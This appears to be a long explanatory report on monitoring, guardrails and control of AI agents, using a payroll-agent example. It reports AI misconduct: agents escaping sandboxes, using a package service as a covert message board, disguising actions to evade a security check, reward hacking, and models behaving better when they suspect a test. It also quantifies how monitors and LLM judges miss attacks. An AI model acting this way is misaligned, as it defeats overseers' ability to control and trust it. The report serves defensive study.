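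A company that rents its model usually can't read the activations, so its first layer of monitoring has to be coded rules or a small model that reads the trace.

### OpenAI's March 2026 system

OpenAI has used both a single strong reviewer and a layered system to monitor its own agents. In March 2026, it had GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its most powerful models, review its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the model examined the agents' tool use and recorded reasoning after each session ended, and sent suspicious cases to people. OpenAI said these reviews covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that the more serious cases reached human reviewers within 30 minutes.

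The remaining 0.1% came mainly from custom or local set-ups. That share is small but not random, and agents in unusual set-ups may behave differently. In the payroll example, 0.1% of traffic is ten sessions a month, the same as the number of corrupted records.

Thirty minutes is fast for a human review, but an agent can do a lot before the review starts. If an agent works for eight hours and does something harmful in the first hour, a monitor that waits for the session to end won't review the action for at least another seven hours. The payroll agent's sessions are short, so the wait would matter less, except for irreversible harm such as disclosing a salary.

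High coverage also does not guarantee high recall. OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged everything employees had independently reported, along with other incidents. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because employees report only what they notice. If there had been 20 such reports, flagging all of them would still be compatible with a recall of 86%, even for the kind of incidents employees notice.

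An OpenAI researcher acknowledged the risk that a model might not report misconduct by another model much like itself, and said that, in practice, several monitors reviewed each session, including older models. Kohli found that nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes, so using several monitors may help less than expected.

### The layered system of October 2026

By October, OpenAI had organised its monitoring into four automated layers, followed by people, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Misalignment here means a model acts against its developers' intentions.

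| Layer | What does the work | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | A very cheap check of the model's internal activity |
| 1 | A model-based reviewer | A reading of what the agent did |
| 2 | An investigative agent | The ability to look things up, which a judge with a single trace lacks |
| 3 | An automated investigation | A fuller inquiry before people take over |
| Human response | People | A decision about what to do |

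The aim is for people to intervene before an incident escalates. Starting with the probes makes economic sense if each later layer costs more per case and handles fewer cases. The later layers check only the cases the probes flag, so the probes' recall limits how many incidents this system can catch, too.

OpenAI tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red teams look for weaknesses. The audits are especially important for estimating recall. Recorded incidents have already been caught, so they may be easier than average to detect. Simulated attacks, which Anthropic also uses, contain only the kinds of harm their designers thought of. An audit of ordinary traffic can find incidents that nobody had noticed or imagined, though it will need a large sample if they are rare.

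In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's monitoring as of July 2026, after a three-week review for the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. Constantin (2026) gives the review's estimates in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 99.2% of internal traffic was eligible for monitoring, compared with between 75% and 94% of all agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models.

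March's 99.9% covers only internal coding traffic, while July's range of 75% to 94% also includes other work by the strongest models, so the July figures are not necessarily worse. A company could truthfully report nearly complete coverage of its coding agents while up to a quarter of its most capable agents' activity was outside the monitor's reach. Any coverage figure should therefore come with a description of the activity it leaves out. "Eligible" is also weaker than "reviewed", since it describes what the monitor is supposed to receive.

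### Monitoring training runs

The July review also found that the monitor did not initially cover reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and is adjusted to make rewarded behaviour more likely. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

Monitoring matters during training because rewarding a model's misconduct makes the model more likely to repeat it. In reward hacking, for example, a model earns the reward without doing the task as intended, perhaps by finding the answer key or exploiting a bug in the grader. A payroll agent trained to make error messages disappear might learn to delete the records that cause them.

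Goodfire tested three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. Its broad definition of reward hacking includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a memorised solution when the instructions said to solve the problem independently. Goodfire measured these rates on benchmarks, not during training.

At rates this high, a small random sample is enough to detect the cheating. If half of all runs involve cheating, ten random runs will all be free of it only 0.1% of the time. But a sample can't stop the training process from rewarding cheating in the runs that nobody checked. To prevent that, the developer has to check every run before the reward takes effect, so a cheap monitor is more valuable for this than for measuring the rate.

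Goodfire argues that using a second language model for this is slow and prohibitively expensive. It cites an Anthropic investigation of security incidents that involved 481 million transcripts. At $2 per million tokens, reading them all once would cost about $1.9 million if they averaged 2,000 tokens each, and about $48 million if they averaged 50,000. A leading AI developer might accept the first sum for a single investigation but would find the second hard to justify as a routine expense. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it benefits if developers consider the alternative too expensive, but the calculation supports its view for long transcripts.

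Its probes caught some cases that a language model missed when reading the agents' reasoning, and they worked on kinds of data not used to build them. Because the probes operate while the model works, a developer could pause a training run once cheating has begun. The developer could also use the alarms to find impossible tasks and faulty graders, and fix them before training continues.

Repairing the task is safer than penalising the model whenever the monitor raises an alarm. Penalising alarms reinforces any change that prevents them, so the model may learn to hide its misconduct instead of stopping. OpenAI lists monitoring agents without encouraging concealment among the challenges for its own system. More generally, a good score on any test is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the test is also a training target.

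### Which stages monitoring covers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) assigns different safeguards to research, internal use and external use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds simulations of deployment, alongside monitoring of training and internal use. A company that rents a model can monitor only some of these stages.

| Stage | OpenAI, for its own models | A payroll company that rents a model |
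|---|---|---|
| Training | Closed environments; monitoring of every reinforcement learning run at or above GPT-6 Astra's level | No access, unless it adapts the model itself |
| Testing | Prepared tests, adversarial audits and deployment simulations; monitoring of evaluations at the same level | Every test session |
| Internal use | Monitoring of nearly all coding traffic, and of a smaller share of all agent traffic as of July | Every trial session |
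| Live use by customers | Safeguards against misuse and misalignment | Sampled, full or layered scoring |

The percentages for OpenAI's coverage apply to its internal agents, so a customer can't use them to work out what share of its own sessions is monitored. A provider's monitor is also unlikely to include the customer's rules. It might detect an agent trying to escape its restrictions, but it couldn't detect that the agent had paid holiday leave at last year's rate. The payroll company therefore needs its own monitoring even if the provider's works perfectly.

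After updating the agent, the company can catch faults sooner on the same budget by scoring sessions earlier. The budget for a 5% sample covers 500 sessions a month. If the company instead scores the first 500 sessions after an update, it reviews all traffic for about a day and a half and has about a 99% chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of sessions (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). With the ordinary sample, it would have scored only about 25 sessions by then and would have a 22% chance. Scoring the first 500 sessions would use up the month's budget, so the company would need some extra money for routine sampling.

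Monitoring is simpler at retirement, when it only has to confirm that nobody still uses the old version. In Kang and Wang's registry, an agent can't be retired until its traffic has stopped, but an active agent could look unused if a department bypasses the company's usual logging.

### Whether monitoring can keep up with growth

Detailed investigations cost far more than routine monitoring. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. METR's investigators used AI to help read the evidence, which included about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the analysis used roughly $400,000 in API credits to run the models, or about $300 per transcript, including the cost of analysing the message-board files.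 OpenAI also had to raise the investigators' usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. A company can afford to investigate only a small number of serious incidents this closely, so it depends on cheaper layers of monitoring to identify them.

Agents' activity is likely to grow quickly. Epoch AI (2026), in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, estimates that the amount of agent work the world's AI chips could support grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and expects slower growth after that. Capacity is only a rough guide to activity, because some chips may be idle or doing other work.

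If the payroll agent's use grew at that rate, it would handle 46,000 sessions a month after a year. The cost of monitoring the same share of sessions would depend on which monitor the company chose. If the monitor's price fell 13-fold, the bill would shrink by about two thirds. But if the company always used the strongest available model and the price only halved, the bill would more than double. Using an old, cheap monitor saves money, but a more capable agent may make mistakes that the old monitor can't recognise.

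The company could instead keep scoring 500 sessions a month. If the failure rate stayed the same, there would be 46 corrupted records. The sample would still include none of them about 60% of the time, but the average number of corrupted records outside it would rise from 9.5 to 45.5.

Scoring everything would find more of those records but produce more false alarms. At a false positive rate of 3%, false alarms would rise from about 300 to 1,380 a month. To keep them at 300, the company would need to reduce the false positive rate to about 0.65% without lowering recall.

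## Checking an action before it takes effect

Monitoring can reveal that the payroll agent has sent someone's wages to the wrong account, but by then the company may be unable to get the money back. The company usually cannot restore a permanently deleted record or recall a message either, so it needs to check these actions before the agent takes them.

Even fast monitoring leaves time for harm. On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training used a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). An agent that acts every ten seconds can take 90 actions in 15 minutes and 900 in two and a half hours.

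A guardrail prevents this by making the agent wait for approval. But every check lengthens the session, and mistaken blocks interrupt legitimate work.

### One guarded tool call

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, built guardrails that intercept each tool call an agent proposes. Suppose an employee asks the payroll agent to pay their wages into a new account. In this design:

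1. The agent proposes a call to the bank-details tool, with an employee number and an account number. The scaffold holds the call, so nothing has changed yet.
2. A language model runs three checks at the same time, using the conversation, the list of tools and the proposed call. They look for missing or invalid values, for a required step that the agent skipped, such as confirming the employee's identity, and for redundant or irrelevant calls.
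3. If all three checks pass, the tool runs.
4. If any check fails, the scaffold tells the agent what is wrong, and the agent revises its plan and tries again.
5. If two retries don't fix the problem, the scaffold blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history.

Because the checks run in parallel, the agent waits only for the slowest one, although the company pays for all three.

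Naik and colleagues tested the guardrails on 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the guardrails turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and 2 of 429 successes into failures. The guardrails raised scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points across six models. Adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt did less for every model, raising Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points.

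Still, four fifths of the failures remained. Claude Opus 4.5's most common mistake was omitting a required call. A guardrail that runs only when the agent proposes a call can't catch an omission if the agent ends the session instead. The results may also somewhat overstate how well the guardrails work, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios, ran the guardrails and scored the outcomes. People agreed with its scoring in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

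### How delay adds up

If the agent checks every step, the added delay is the number of steps multiplied by the time per check.

| Time per check | Added to a 200-step session |
|---|---|
| 25 milliseconds | 5 seconds |
| 95 milliseconds | 19 seconds |
| 1 second | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 16 minutes 40 seconds |

An employee might not notice an extra 19 seconds spread over a long session, but would notice 17 minutes. For an overnight job, even the longer delay may be acceptable. The agent's own speed also matters. If each step takes ten seconds, the session lasts 33 minutes without checks, and five-second checks lengthen it by half.

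*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail at Uber that takes a median of 95 milliseconds. Uber lists the appropriate requests and replies for each customer-facing agent. A language model checks every user message and every final reply against the list and answers "allow" or "block".

The model is fast partly because it answers with a single token. About 93% of its input is instructions and policy that are the same every time, so the server can reuse its earlier processing of them. The model also uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. With servers tuned for this work, the median check time fell to between 19 and 25 milliseconds, excluding network and application delays, and 90% of checks finished within about 61 milliseconds. Models that Uber accessed through OpenAI's and Anthropic's services couldn't consistently meet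 its limit of 100 milliseconds.

A smaller model saved little time and made many more errors. One with 3 billion parameters took a median of 81 milliseconds but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, compared with at least 99% for the model Uber chose.

On Pal and colleagues' benchmark, the guardrail blocked 3.6% of acceptable messages and approved 4.7% of unacceptable ones. Given only a general description of the agent, the same model approved 25.0% of unacceptable messages. The list helped most with harmless requests outside the agent's job, such as asking the payroll agent to book a flight. It raised detection of these from 57% to 94%. A list of forbidden requests caught only 15% of them, because nobody can list everything an agent isn't for. Uber reports false blocks below 1% and false approvals below 2% in live use.

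Uber's guardrail doesn't inspect tool calls, so it wouldn't run at every step of a 200-step session. In a payroll agent, it could stop a reply that reveals a colleague's salary, but it couldn't stop the agent from overwriting a bank account before replying. Pal and colleagues plan to extend the checks to tool calls. Those checks may be slower if the model needs to read more of the session to judge each call.

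### How false blocks add up

Suppose each check wrongly blocks a share f of acceptable actions, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false block in n checks is

- 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| False block rate per check | 200-step sessions with at least one false block |
|---|---|
| 0.025% | 5% |
| 0.4% | 55% |
| 0.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 87% |

A guardrail that rarely blocks an acceptable action can therefore still interrupt most long sessions. To interrupt no more than one session in twenty, it could wrongly block only about one acceptable action in 4,000.

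Naik and colleagues also report a false positive rate of 0.5%, but they count the share of whole scenarios that the guardrails spoiled, which excludes false alarms from which the agent recovered. The scenarios averaged only about two rounds of tool calls, so the rate is roughly 0.2% per round if spread evenly. At that rate, false positives would still interrupt 36% of sessions with 200 rounds.

The 0.4% rate comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in auto mode an LLM judge approves or blocks actions that would otherwise need the user's permission. Anthropic measured the rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees.

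Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the judge misunderstands what an employee has authorised, it may block several actions in the same session, so false blocks would fall in fewer sessions than the formula predicts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, counting both justified and false ones. Many actions in Gusto's sessions would have been safe enough to skip the judge, which also lowers that percentage.

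The harm from a false block depends on what happens next. In auto mode, the agent receives the judge's reason for the block and tries another way to do the task. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, so a false block usually leads to just one retry. If every block stopped the session until someone responded, a false-block rate of 0.4% per step would interrupt more than half of 200-step sessions.

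Retries also give a bad action more chances to get through. If a judge misses 17% of bad actions and its errors are independent, an agent that makes three attempts has a 43% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.83³). Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block, but the guardrail must also work when the agent ignores its instructions.

### The cost of rereading the session

An action can be harmless or harmful depending on what came before it. Changing a bank account is fine if the employee asked for it, so the judge needs some of the session's history. If each step adds t tokens and the judge reads everything so far at each of n steps, the total is

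- t × (1 + 2 + … + n) = t × n(n + 1)/2

If a judge rereads the session's history at every step, the total number of tokens it processes grows roughly with the square of the session's length, as it does for an agent that rereads its own history. For example, a 200-step payroll session with 250 tokens per step contains 50,000 tokens, but the judge processes about 5 million.

Caching reduces the cost because providers charge less for text the judge has already processed if the next request begins with it. The table assumes $2 per million new tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens.

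| What the judge reads | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The finished session, once | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| The whole history at every step | $10 | $250 |
| The whole history at every step, with caching | $1.10 | $25 |
| Only the last 20 steps, at every step | $1.90 | $10 |

Caching saves about nine tenths of the cost here, but the remaining cost still grows with the square of the session's length. Reading only the last 20 steps makes the cost proportional to length. For the shorter session, this is more expensive than caching because the text starts at a different point each time, so the judge can't reuse the cache. The judge could also miss something important, such as an employee's instruction at step 3 not to change the bank account.

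Anthropic shortens the history by removing the agent's own messages and the results of its tools, so the judge sees only what the user wrote and which calls the agent made. Another option is to have ordinary code track a few facts, such as whether the employee has confirmed their identity and whether the agent has opened anyone else's record. The judge can then read these facts instead of the events behind them.

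### How often automatic approval goes wrong

Claude Code checks actions in stages. Fixed rules approve reading and searching files because these actions change nothing. They also approve edits inside the project because the user can review them through version control. Most other actions go to a fast filter that answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the judge reconsiders it, this time reasoning before deciding.

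Anthropic tested the judge on ordinary tool calls, real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False blocks, 10,000 ordinary calls | Missed, 52 overreaching actions | Missed, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false blocks but lets more bad actions through. Running it only on actions the filter flags saves time. If the filter took 0.2 seconds and the reasoning took five, the average check would take about 0.6 seconds, because only about one action in twelve needs both. Over 200 checks, that adds about two minutes, compared with 17 if every action went through both stages.

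Because there were only 52 overreaching actions, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge detected the danger but misjudged what the user had authorised. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, an employee who asks the payroll agent to sort out a missing payment may not want it to change their bank details.

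Hiding the agent's messages from the judge prevents the agent from persuading it to approve a bad action. Hiding tool results protects the judge from prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. But without the tool results, the judge can't tell whether an employee number came from the staff directory or the agent made it up, though code could easily check this.

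Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the judge with synthetic cases. Anthropic has since changed the judge, reducing its miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. In another test, the judge blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, far more than people approving commands by hand did.

An outside test of an earlier version was much less favourable. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a study in which Claude Code performed tasks such as cancelling jobs and restarting services. The requests varied in how specific they were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 20% of the acceptable ones. BestHub's figures imply that 51 of the 115 never reached the judge, because the fixed rules had already let them through.

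The 81% figure comes from a second-hand account of a test built around unclear authorisation, so it isn't an estimate for everyday use. But the gap between 17% and 81% suggests that a judge's miss rate depends heavily on how clearly users state what they want. A payroll department should test its guardrail with the vague requests its employees send.

### The case for firm limits

Some security specialists argue that firm limits should do most of the work. A limit applies whatever the agent or a judge concludes about an action. For a payroll agent, the company could use:

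- Narrow permissions: the agent can correct leave records but can't delete employees
- An isolated environment: the agent can reach the payroll database but not the internet
- Fixed rules: the agent can't change bank details unless the employee has confirmed their identity in that session
- Spending caps: the agent can pay at most $1,000 per correction and $10,000 a day
- Undo: the company holds every change of bank details for 24 hours before it takes effect

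These limits are quick to check, and checking them gives the same result every time. They also bound the harm from a bad decision. A judge that catches 83% of wrong payments might still miss the largest one, but the daily cap limits the loss to $10,000 even if the judge misses them all. The 24-hour hold makes a change reversible, so a slower, more careful check can happen that evening without keeping anyone waiting.

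Aviatrix argues for putting such limits outside the software that runs the agent. A hijacked agent or a compromised software package can produce requests that pass checks inside that software, but a separate network control can still block the destination. Aviatrix sells network containment, so it benefits from this argument. The argument holds when the harm requires a connection the agent doesn't need, but a network control doesn't help if the agent misuses a connection it does need, such as the one to the payroll database.

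The main weakness of firm limits is that a permitted action can still be wrong. If the agent is allowed to correct pay by up to $1,000, it can also add $900 to the wrong person's pay. Tighter limits prevent more mistakes but make the agent less useful. Anthropic also finds isolated environments laborious to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and any network access weakens the isolation.

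Limits can also fail because someone configured them badly. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet and from one another. The agents got round this by using an internal service for software packages to reach the internet and by writing files to it as a message board. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

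The main dispute between evaluation-first and enforcement-first approaches is how much harm a company can define in advance. Code can check a payment against a $1,000 limit, but it can't enforce "make only the correction the employee meant" because that requires interpreting a conversation. A company that handles mostly standard requests can rely more on limits, while one whose employees make varied or ambiguous requests will depend more on a judge.

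### Reserving the judge for risky actions

Fixed rules can also decide which actions need a judge. Suppose 195 of the 200 steps in a payroll session read records or do calculations, and the other five change pay or bank details. The comparison below assumes five seconds per check, a false block rate of 0.5%, and a judge that reads the whole history without caching.

| | Judge checks every step | Judge checks five steps |
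|---|---|---|
| Added delay | 17 minutes | 25 seconds |
| Sessions with a false block | 63% | 2.5% |
| Cost of reading | $10 | at most $0.50 |

This makes even a slow, careful judge practical. However, the company has to be right that the other 195 steps are safe to exempt. Reading a colleague's salary changes nothing in the database, but it allows the agent to reveal the figure later, so the company should also check the final reply. It should test its exemptions as thoroughly as it tests the judge, since the judge doesn't review exempt actions.

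The judge can also work better when software gathers facts for it. Before Claude Code runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the software shows the judge what the user would lose. Before the agent shares code, the software checks whether the destination is public or private. Anthropic designed the judge never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks. A payroll company could apply the same rule to bulk exports of salaries.

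### Turning test failures into rules

Microsoft has released two open-source tools that connect testing with enforcement. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* introduces a tool that converts written requirements into tests. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, or ACS, describes a common way to apply rules while an agent runs. QCon AI's *From Intent to Enforcement* (2026), the abstract of a Microsoft talk, presents them as parts of one loop. For the payroll agent, it might work like this:

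1. The payroll department writes a requirement: the agent must confirm an employee's identity before changing bank details.
2. ASSERT generates conversations that test it. In one, an employee says they are travelling, can't log in and need the change today.
3. The tests run against the agent and record its tool calls. Suppose they show that it sometimes gives in.
4. The company adds an ACS rule that blocks the bank-details tool unless the session's record shows a confirmed identity.
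5. The tests stay in the release gate, so a later version can't go live if the protection has stopped working.
6. Incidents in live use lead to new tests and rules.

The rule in step 4 is better than telling the agent to be firmer, because it works even if the agent gives in. But the company might not have thought of the rule without the tests.

ACS can apply rules at eight points, including before a session starts, before and after a tool call, and before the final reply. At each point, the software running the agent sends ACS a policy and a snapshot of the situation. ACS returns a verdict, which the software must enforce. ACS has no memory of its own, so the snapshot must include anything relevant from earlier in the session. Microsoft gives previous tool calls and approvals as examples. ACS therefore doesn't have to reread the whole history, but the rule will block a legitimate change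 if the snapshot leaves out the identity check.

Microsoft describes ACS as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same verdict. But a policy can also call an LLM judge (Microsoft, 2026), and that part of the decision is only as consistent as the judge. ACS is also "fail-closed", so it refuses an action when it can't complete the check. This is the safer default for a payment, but it makes the agent depend on the checking system. If one check in a thousand failed for technical reasons, about 18% of 200-step sessions would have at least one action blocked as a result.

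### Shifting the load between stages

OpenAI's November 2026 account of its safeguards describes four layers: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can access, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model's own behaviour to prevent harm, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It uses three nested barriers: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI evaluates these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them.

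Isolation offers less protection once employees use the model in their work, because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. Before this use begins, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily monitors can detect misconduct, partly by replaying records of earlier coding sessions. Once it begins, OpenAI by default requires employees who use its coding agent, Codex, to turn on Auto-Review, which assesses potentially risky actions and refers them back to the user.

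In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs measured how much a check like this protects against prompt injection. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. With full access, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the attacker's instructions in 19% of runs without a reviewer and 5.8% with Auto-review on. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. Three Claude models in auto mode never carried out the instructions in 720 attempts, but Anthropic's latest models averaged 0.09% without auto mode, so most of their resistance came from the models themselves.

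OpenAI can also stop its research models in an emergency with a system called Control Room, which, according to 日本時事新聞, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room itself becomes unavailable, frontier research models stop as well. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which arises because the servers store each permission to run for a short time instead of checking it afresh. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take three or four more actions in 35 seconds. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a mathematics problem, and at that rate a group of that size could take about 35,000.

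In response to the September incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated how the agent had reached the chatbot. It then tightened its firm limits by adding blocks in two independent layers.

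## Why agents that pass their tests still fail in use

An agent can pass every test its developers wrote and still do something they never thought to test for. This happened in 2026 with a model that OpenAI's own employees were using. The company published the case on 20 July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*.

### The model that OpenAI took offline

OpenAI had trained a model to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. While monitoring the model during limited internal use, OpenAI found failures that its tests had missed.

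One failure came during a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, an internal chat service, but under the contest's rules, entrants publish on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules, although its sandbox should have prevented it from doing so. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the result. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

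In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to retrieve them. When a security check stopped it, it disguised what it was doing and tried again. It told the user that it was avoiding the check.

Short tests are bad at finding such failures. A test that ended after 30 minutes would have missed the publication on GitHub, because the model needed an hour to get out. Checks on single actions can also miss a problem that builds up over a session. For example, the payroll agent might look up a manager's name, draft a message in that name and then cite the message as approval for a pay rise, and each step could look acceptable by itself.

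OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions in long sessions, which the model had been bad at.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole session, and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the agent had done and when the monitor had intervened.

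It then restored limited access.

### What the replay test showed

Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity. OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks between restoring access and publishing the case.

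OpenAI gives no counts, and a small set can't rule out occasional serious misses. The model also didn't always attempt the same action in the replays, because its behaviour varies between runs and OpenAI could only partly reconstruct the original conditions. A replay with no problems may therefore mean that the safeguards worked, or that the model didn't attempt the action in that run.

The severity ratings are debatable too. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. If a payroll agent tried to delete a table of salaries and the request timed out, the company should count that as a serious failure, because the next request might succeed.

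### Patching failures or removing their cause

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the case, but argued that the company had not fixed the main problem. In Mowshowitz's view, the model prioritizes completing its task over following its instructions and doing what the user obviously wants. Better memory for instructions may help somewhat, but forgetting the rule was not why the model got out of its sandbox. If OpenAI fixes each weakness as a model finds it, a more capable model will find others. Mowshowitz wanted evidence that the model now rarely attempts misaligned actions, but OpenAI mostly reported that its safeguards catch more of them.

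OpenAI had already conceded part of this in its post, writing that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Its answer is to combine tests with limited release, close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. Mowshowitz accepts these as extra layers of defence, but not as a long-term substitute for a model that doesn't try to get round its restrictions.

Turning incidents into tests works better when the list of possible failures is fixed. Suppose the payroll agent can fail in 100 ways, each occurring once in 10,000 sessions. If the company notices every failure and permanently fixes each kind it sees, about 37 kinds will remain after one month, 14 after two and 5 after three. But if all 100 come from a single tendency, such as getting around any obstacle to finishing a task, each new tool or model may create more kinds of failure.

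A company can estimate which situation it is in by counting the kinds of failure it has seen exactly once. If 25 kinds appeared once each in this month's 10,000 sessions, the Good–Turing estimate is that about 25 of the next 10,000 sessions will fail in ways the company hasn't yet seen. The loop is working if this number falls month after month, but the company is probably fixing symptoms if it stays level.

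OpenAI's case offers some support for the loop. Limited use exposed the failures before wider release, and OpenAI found that when the model improved on the tests derived from incidents, it also behaved more safely in live use. But the break-in at Hugging Face that same month also involved agents getting round restrictions to succeed at a task. This fits Mowshowitz's view that the cause is general, though it didn't directly test OpenAI's repairs, which were made for employees' use of one model. Companies should therefore count attempts to get round restrictions separately from successes. If the number of attempts stays the same while the monitor stops more of them, the agent itself hasn't become safer.

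### Incidents that nobody notices

Developers can't turn a failure into a test until someone finds it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while collecting material for METR. That incident had happened in January, so no test could be based on it for about seven months.

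Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Incidents may become harder to notice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

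凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives figures from a test in which AISI asked models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

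### Agents that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Apollo Research (2026) warns that this ability can undermine test evidence, because a model may behave more safely when it recognises a test.

Suppose an agent takes a share a of its sessions for tests, fails at rate r in those sessions, and fails at rate q in the others. Its overall failure rate is

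- a × r + (1 − a) × q

A payroll agent might never fail when it suspects a test but fail 1% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs but only 5% of live sessions, it will fail on average in 0.04% of test runs and 0.95% of live sessions, or 95 of 10,000 live sessions a month. This agent has a 30% chance of completing 3,000 test runs without a failure, a result that is supposed to rule out more than ten bad sessions a month.

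In AISI's test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. This doesn't mean the model believed it was being tested, and a model that does believe so may still behave normally. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than Anthropic's other recent models did. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

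Anthropic has tried to measure when evaluation awareness affects what a model does. In its audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript, and a judge then scores how strongly awareness is connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored above the threshold, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct the audit results for this effect.

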